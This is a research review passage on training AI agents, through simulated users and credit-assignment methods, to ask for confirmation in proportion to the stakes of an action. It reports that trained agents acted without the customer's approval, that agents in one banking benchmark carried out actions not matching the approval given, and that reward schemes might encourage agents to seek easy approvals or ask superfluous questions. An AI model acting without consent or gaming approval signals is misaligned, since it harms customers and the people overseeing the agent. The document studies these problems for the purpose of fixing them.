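|---|---|---|
| Restore the full reply | 11.0 points | 100% |
| Ask the customer once to repeat | 4.5 points | 41% |
| Ask whenever anything is masked | 1.3 points | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 points | 14% |

So one well-placed request recovered more of the loss than frequent asking did. But when Bao and colleagues audited the forks, they found labeling errors in 45 of them. In most of those, no required booking detail had been lost. In the other 105 forks, a single request recovered 25% of the loss. They give no corrected figure for frequent asking, so the advantage of the single request may be smaller than it appears in the table.

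The agents also had trouble recognizing which details they were missing, so they could ask many questions without asking the one they needed to. When Bao and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter agents which booking details the customer had not yet provided, the agents flagged 62% to 65% of the missing ones, but also 53% to 58% of the ones they already had.

#### When the customer's "yes" is lost

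All of those requests were for lost information, but Bao and colleagues also measured confirmation directly, which is rare. Sometimes the masked part of a retail customer's reply was the "yes" to a proposed action. The untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time.

Training had taught the agent to act without getting a required answer from the customer. The reward checked only the final database, and the customer had always replied during training. If nearly all of those replies were approvals, the agent could have learned to act after any reply, regardless of its content. Its confirmation request would then be a formality.

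However, the result compares a trained agent with an untrained one, not two agents trained with different users. Bao and colleagues give no matching figure for agents trained with masked replies. Those agents would have encountered a lost "yes" many times, and might have learned to ask again or, equally, that going ahead usually works because the customer had in fact agreed.

### Credit for the right turn

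Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, adds credit for individual turns to GRPO's shared credit. It compares turns where the agent faced the same situation in different rollouts.

Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the customer, on what the task needs, what is missing and how its recent tool calls turned out. In ToolWOZ, two turns count as the same situation if the notes match on the type of booking, the pending action, which details are known and the result of the last tool call. The details themselves can differ. When turns from at least three of the eight rollouts match, each gets

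A = rollout's advantage + (G − average G in the situation) / reward spread

where G is the rollout's final reward, reduced by 5% for every turn still to come.

Suppose half of the eight rollouts succeed, so the reward spread is 0.5. In three of the eight, the agent has found some restaurants but doesn't yet have the day the customer wants. In two of these, it asks for the day and succeeds three and five turns later, so G is 0.86 and 0.77. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails, so G is 0. GRPO would give these three turns +1, +1 and −1. STAGPO gives them about +1.63, +1.46 and −2.09, so the decision to ask gets its own extra credit.

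STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success in ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%, and the 2-billion-parameter agent's from 72.0% to 76.8%, when 40% of sentences were masked in both training and testing. STAGPO depended on a warm-up in which the model imitated 33 of its own successful conversations. Without the warm-up, the smaller agent reached only 67.1%. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the smaller agent scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 39.6% with GRPO after the same warm-up, so better credit assignment made little difference there. STAGPO still derives credit from whether the task succeeded, so it can't teach an agent to seek consent when that consent doesn't change the outcome.

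#### Learning from the customer's next reply

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, instead assigned credit based on the customer's reaction. Their simulated customer privately labels each of its own replies. The label is +1 if the customer confirms an action, supplies requested information or ends the conversation satisfied, 0 if the reply is vague, and −1 if the customer asks for an explanation, challenges the agent or changes its mind. Training compares each label with those at the same point in the other rollouts for the task, and adds half of the resulting advantage to the ordinary one. The control agents trained with the same customer but without credit from the labels.

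Across nine sets of tasks from τ-bench and its successors, average success rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one, over three training runs each. Most of the gain came from telecom, where customers operate their own phones and report what happened. Without the two telecom sets, the average gains shrink to 2.7 and 0.4 points. Airline and retail customers can't see the database, so their replies are weaker evidence that the agent did the right thing.

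The labels are a risky training signal for confirmation. If an agent asks for approval and the customer spots a wrong date, the turn gets −1, although asking prevented a mistake. If the customer approves, the turn gets +1. The final outcome still has more influence than the labels, which limits the damage. Zhao, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can reward unnecessary questions and penalize an agent for correctly refusing a request.

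In a training run that recorded every reply, the share labeled as confirmations rose from 26.5% in the first third to 37.2% in the last. The agent may have been making better proposals or asking for more easy approvals. We can't tell whether the extra credit caused the rise without the same figures for the control agent.

### Why realistic users helped and incomplete replies did not

These results conflict less than they seem to. Bao and colleagues used a role-played customer throughout and made only the line worse, so they never compared a realistic user with an unrealistic one.

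Losing sentences at random also teaches an agent something different from dealing with a person who withholds information. A person's next message depends on what the agent asked, so a better question can get a better answer. Masking removes sentences regardless of the question. One defense is to have the customer say everything more than once, which helps when sentences are being lost but is tedious otherwise. The agents seem to have learned something like this. When tested with complete replies, the agent trained at a masking rate of 0.4 got 28.7 sentences per conversation from customers, compared with 19.1 for the agent trained with complete replies, in no more turns.

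The tasks probably matter too. Suh and colleagues found their largest gains in open-ended writing and none in mathematics or coding. With Ditto-8B as the test user, MIMESIS brought no gain on τ-bench. Bao and colleagues used only retail and booking tasks, where there may have been less to gain from changing the user. The hidden-rule puzzle is an exception, since it has a correct answer, yet Phan and colleagues' agent did much better at it after training with MIMESIS.

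Credit assignment also seems to be part of the explanation. Training the 2-billion-parameter agent in ToolWOZ with masked instead of complete replies lowered its success with masked replies from about 67% to 62.5% under GRPO after the warm-up, but raised it from 72.9% to 76.8% under STAGPO. Each figure rests on only two or three training runs. For the larger agent, the choice of training user made almost no difference under STAGPO (80.8% and 81.5%). Poor credit assignment can't be the full explanation, because Suh and colleagues improved their assistant with a single score for each conversation.

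The most plausible reading is that a realistic user helps when its reactions give the agent information about the agent's behavior and the training method can link the reactions to that behavior. None of these experiments varied whether the customer objects to wrong actions and accepts right ones, which is the reaction that matters for confirmation.

### Which studies looked at asking

Most of the evidence is about task success. The earlier experiment with patient and impatient users counted the agent's questions, but it included no actions for the user to approve.

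| Study | What differed in training | Main measure | Evidence about asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Role-played or fine-tuned user | People's preferences and judges' scores | None |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user | Scores in eight environments | Score on a task of asking clarifying questions |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o as the user | Scores in eight environments | Score on the same clarifying task; number of productive turns, but not compared between training users |
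| Bao and colleagues | Share of the user's sentences that arrived | Task success | How often agents asked after a loss, what one request was worth, and what they did when a "yes" was lost |
| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Credit for the user's reactions, with the same user | Task success | How often the user confirmed, without figures for the control |

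## Designing a simulated user that rewards proportionate checking

A developer who wants an agent to check in proportion to the stakes can use the asking threshold to predict what each simulated user would teach it. Suppose an airline's agent can make three kinds of change. A mistake loses 20 if the agent moves a seat, 200 if it rebooks a flight and 2,000 if it cancels a non-refundable ticket. As before, the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a right action gains 10, a question loses 1 and the user refuses 3% of right actions, unless the table gives other values. The reward has to include these losses, which a final-state reward leaves out.

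The table shows the best policy with each simulated user, assuming the agent goes ahead after a yes. In the last column, the agent can also decline, which earns and risks nothing.

| Simulated user | Asking threshold | Seat (20) | Flight (200) | Ticket (2,000) | Ticket, if the agent can decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 65 | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Catches every error, but a question costs 5 | 265 | Act | Act | Ask | Ask |
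| Catches 13.6% of errors, like Anthropic's paid testers | 476 | Act | Act | Ask | Decline |
| Refuses everything | 540 | Act | Act | Ask | Decline |
| Approves everything | None | Act | Act | Act | Decline |
| Approves everything, with a bonus of 2 for confirming | 0 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Decline |

The impatient perfect detector, the inattentive user and the user who refuses everything all lead the agent to ask only about the ticket, so a developer couldn't tell from the number of questions which of them the agent had trained with. Letting the agent decline distinguishes only the perfect detector, because the agent then declines the ticket cancellation with both of the others. Asking a user who always refuses has the same result as declining, but with a penalty of 1, and asking the inattentive user is worth less than doing nothing.

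### Perfect or realistic vigilance

An agent trained with the perfect detector learns to trust approval more than it should, even though this is the only user in the table that gets the agent to ask about both the flight and the ticket but not the seat. Asking about the ticket is worth 8.5 on average with the perfect detector but −26 with people who catch 13.6% of errors, because they approve most wrong cancellations.

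Training with a realistic user has the opposite fault. The agent learns to rebook flights without asking, which earns 5.8 on average, although asking an attentive customer would have earned 8.5. If it can decline, it also learns to turn down ticket cancellations that an attentive customer could have approved safely. In both cases the agent is responding correctly to its training user, so better training with the same user wouldn't solve the problem.

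A partial solution is to make the detection rate depend on what the request contains as well as on the user. Hossain and colleagues found that people stopped 45% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, and 57% when they also saw the exact tool call. False refusals rose from 8% to 10%. With those rates, the asking threshold falls from 202 to 175, so a question about the flight becomes worth asking. However, the median decision also took 23 seconds instead of 16, and if the penalty for asking rose in proportion, the threshold would instead rise to 213.

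For the ticket, asking is worth about −2.3 even with the most informative request in that study, which people used to stop 76% of unsafe actions, so declining is still better. If the agent also halved its error rate to 1%, asking would be worth about 2.7. A simulated user should therefore reward the agent for making its proposals clear, but the agent also needs to check its own work before it asks.

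### Paying for what the answer changes

Designers can also reward each question according to what the reply changes. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) did this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with CIGAsk, a method for training models to ask clarifying questions. In a typical task, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can answer at once or ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year.

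A frozen copy of the model scores each question by its counterfactual information gain:

gain = log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply − the same log-probability with the reply deleted

The question stays in the conversation in both cases, so only the reply can earn credit. The reward in the vague-question case instead compared the conversation before and after the whole exchange. CIGAsk adds 0.3 times the gain to the credit for that question. It also adds an ambiguity bonus at the end, based on labels in the data. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

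Li and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained each version once. The answer score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

| Reward | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| With information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
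| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

Information gain alone made little difference to how often the model asked. It mostly improved the questions, while the model learned from the labels when to ask. Even the full version asked questions about a quarter of the clear requests.

The method also depends on the simulated user giving the right reply. When a 7-billion-parameter model played the user instead of GPT-4o, the answer score was 78.3. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score was 67.7 and the agent asked much less often, querying only 46% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues checked a small sample of eight replies from each model. The larger model stuck to what the user meant in all eight, but the smaller one did so in only one. In one case, the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the smaller model answered research and development when its instructions said administrative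 costs. After a wrong reply like this, the agent gets little or no reward for asking a good question.

Nobody has applied this to confirmation in the work described here, but a simulated database makes it simple in principle. The developer can run the proposed call on a copy of the database and compare the result with what happened after the user replied. A request that stops a wrong action earns L, one that blocks a right action loses V, and one that changes nothing earns zero, all minus the cost of asking. The average is

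q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·V − c

which is positive exactly when asking beats acting.

Useful cases are rare. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of a wrong proposal, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain none. In those groups, the agent learns only that questions are penalized.

### Weighing a question before asking it

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that makes a similar comparison while the agent is working, with no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates the weights and estimates how good the agent's next action would then be. The agent asks only if the value of asking, minus the burden of reading and answering the question,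 is higher than the value of acting now.

In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. The value of acting also includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake. In a test on ambiguous questions, one version asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked only 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. A rival method that asked questions until its confidence was fairly high rose from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

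An agent with tools may reasonably change a customer's seat without asking first, because the customer can ask for the old seat back. But if it cancels a non-refundable ticket, correcting it afterward doesn't recover the money. REVOIR would need information about which actions are reversible, and its imagined user would need to detect mistakes at a realistic rate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a user who brushed off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which the imagined user never did. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the agent's answer was final, but a brush-off is easier to notice than a yes given without checking.

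They also compared the simulated user's verdicts on 89 final answers with people's. The simulated user accepted 71 and people accepted 74, but the simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected, and rejected 10 that people accepted. Six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. So even a simulator with a realistic approval rate may reject different answers than people do.

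### Execute, ask or refuse

Another approach is to label the right decision in advance, so that training doesn't depend on how a user replies. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model that reviews each tool call an agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The guard learned by imitating labels, with no simulated user and no reinforcement learning.

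The data consist of 9,203 proposed actions. Half come from eight working office systems, such as a password manager and a ticketing system, and the rest come from five existing benchmarks. Two language models labeled each action using 14 rules, and the researchers settled disagreements. The rules call for a question when, for example, a payment has no amount, two files share a name, or a single action is irreversible and has a large effect. Some actions come with a note about the user, who may be cautious and want to confirm irreversible steps, or permissive and have approved routine work in advance.

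On 1,436 test actions, the guard chose the labeled decision 91.0% of the time. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 72.7% of the time, with corresponding error rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. Some of that gap must exist because the guard learned this particular set of rules. On an email system left out of training, its accuracy fell to 85.4%, against 80.8% for Opus, and it asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed.

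A developer can adjust the balance without retraining. Unless refusal is the most probable choice, the guard executes an action only if

probability of execute / (probability of execute + probability of ask) ≥ τ

Raising τ makes the agent ask more questions. The best balance of the two errors came at 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for the ticketing system. Even a separate setting for each system is coarse, because the seat and the ticket could both come up in the same booking system and they need different thresholds. With a perfect detector and the values used above, an agent should ask about the seat if the chance of error exceeds 6.4%, but about the ticket if it exceeds only 0.065%.

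Safety Sentry shows that a model can learn from labels when to ask the user, and that this differs between users. When the researchers removed the examples with user notes from training, accuracy on cases with notes fell from 87.5% to 74.3%. But the model gets no practice at describing an action so that a customer can spot a mistake, or at responding when the customer says no. An agent could learn when to ask from such labels and learn the other two skills from a simulated user.

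### Building the simulated user

The most basic design choice is to separate the user's decision from its wording. In Proactivity-Gym, fixed rules make the decision and a language model phrases the reply. When an agent asks for confirmation, a program could compare the proposed call with the customer's goal, then approve or refuse at random, using set rates for catching wrong calls and for refusing correct ones. The developer could then change those rates without changing how the customer writes. Proactivity-Gym has shown that this design works for testing agents, but whether it improves training is unknown.

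The program should always see the actual call, but the simulated customer should be able to object only to what a real customer would see. If the agent's request leaves out a cancellation fee, the customer can't object to it. If the request mentions the fee, the customer notices it with a probability set by the developer. The agent then has a reason to mention the fee, at least if the reward counts the loss. Hossain and colleagues' results support the idea that people catch more errors when they have more information, although people given the fullest explanation still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Cuadron and colleagues' check also helped when a simulated customer saw a summary of the call, but it was used only at test time, and training an agent this way is untested.

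Planting wrong proposals would give the agent enough practice with refusals. A lookup could return a similar customer's reservation, or the customer could change their mind late in the conversation, as Mei Kovacs does about her water bottle. But planting too many would teach the agent to ask too much. If 20% of proposals were wrong instead of 2%, the threshold with a perfect detector would fall from 65 to about 6, and the agent would ask about every seat. To prevent this, the developer would have to give planted errors less weight in training or make sure they come with the same warning signs as natural ones. Experimenters have planted errors to measure how well people catch them, but the case for planting them in training rests only on the arithmetic.

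Patience and vigilance should also vary, but mixing users is not enough by itself. Suppose half the users catch every error and half catch 13.6%. An agent that can't tell them apart will treat them all as users who catch 57%, with a threshold of 114. It will ask about both the flight and the ticket, or decline the ticket if it can. To adapt, it needs clues in the conversation, such as a customer approving a long list of details within seconds. These traits should stay fixed within a group of rollouts for the same task, as patience did in M R and colleagues' experiment. That experiment tested patience in training, though only for clarifying questions and with one kind of user at a time, and varying vigilance remains untested.

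### A test plan

The most useful experiment would be to train the same agent with each simulated user in the table, changing nothing else. Bao and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up can give quite different results, so each version would need several training runs.

The main result should be how often each agent asks at each size of loss in otherwise identical tasks. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, built 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature, such as the stakes or whether the action can be undone. A simple keyword rule agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so overall agreement with human labels isn't enough. Pairs that differ in only one feature are hard to write, though, and 13 of the 24 meant to vary stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

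The agent also has to do the task rather than just say what it would do, because all ten models asked less often when they had to act with tools than when they judged an action shown to them. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Superfluous and missing questions should be counted separately, because a single score can hide one of them. AppWorld-UL's main score, for example, penalizes only missing questions. In a simulated environment, the developer knows the loss and the user's detection rate and can measure how often the agent is wrong, so they can use the formula to classify each question as worth asking or not. Software should do the counting from the record of tool calls. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, language models' trust ratings mostly followed how well the agent did the task and were fairly insensitive to whether it had gone further than the user wanted.

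To check that the agent respects refusals, the test should include simulated customers who say no. It should then search the database for the refused action and for any revised version the customer hasn't approved. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, agents carried out actions needing approval in 255 attempts, and in 41 of these the actions did not match the approval given beforehand. That count doesn't show how many went against an explicit no, so a test should record those cases separately.

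Each agent should then be tested with simulated users it hasn't trained with, including users played by different language models, users with different detection rates, and users that always approve or always refuse. An agent that has learned to ask only out of habit would ask about the seat as often as about the ticket, and might go ahead even after a refusal.

The last step is to test a sample of people, and Yan's simulated day is a good model for the test, with some changes. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, so 35 people give 245 judgments of excessive actions, but a good agent would make mistakes far less often. Planting one mistake per person among many correct actions is more realistic but requires many more people. If the true detection rate is about 14%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 500 people. Participants should also lose something, such as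 part of their payment, when they approve a mistake. The developer can then put the measured detection and false refusal rates into the simulated user for the next round of training.
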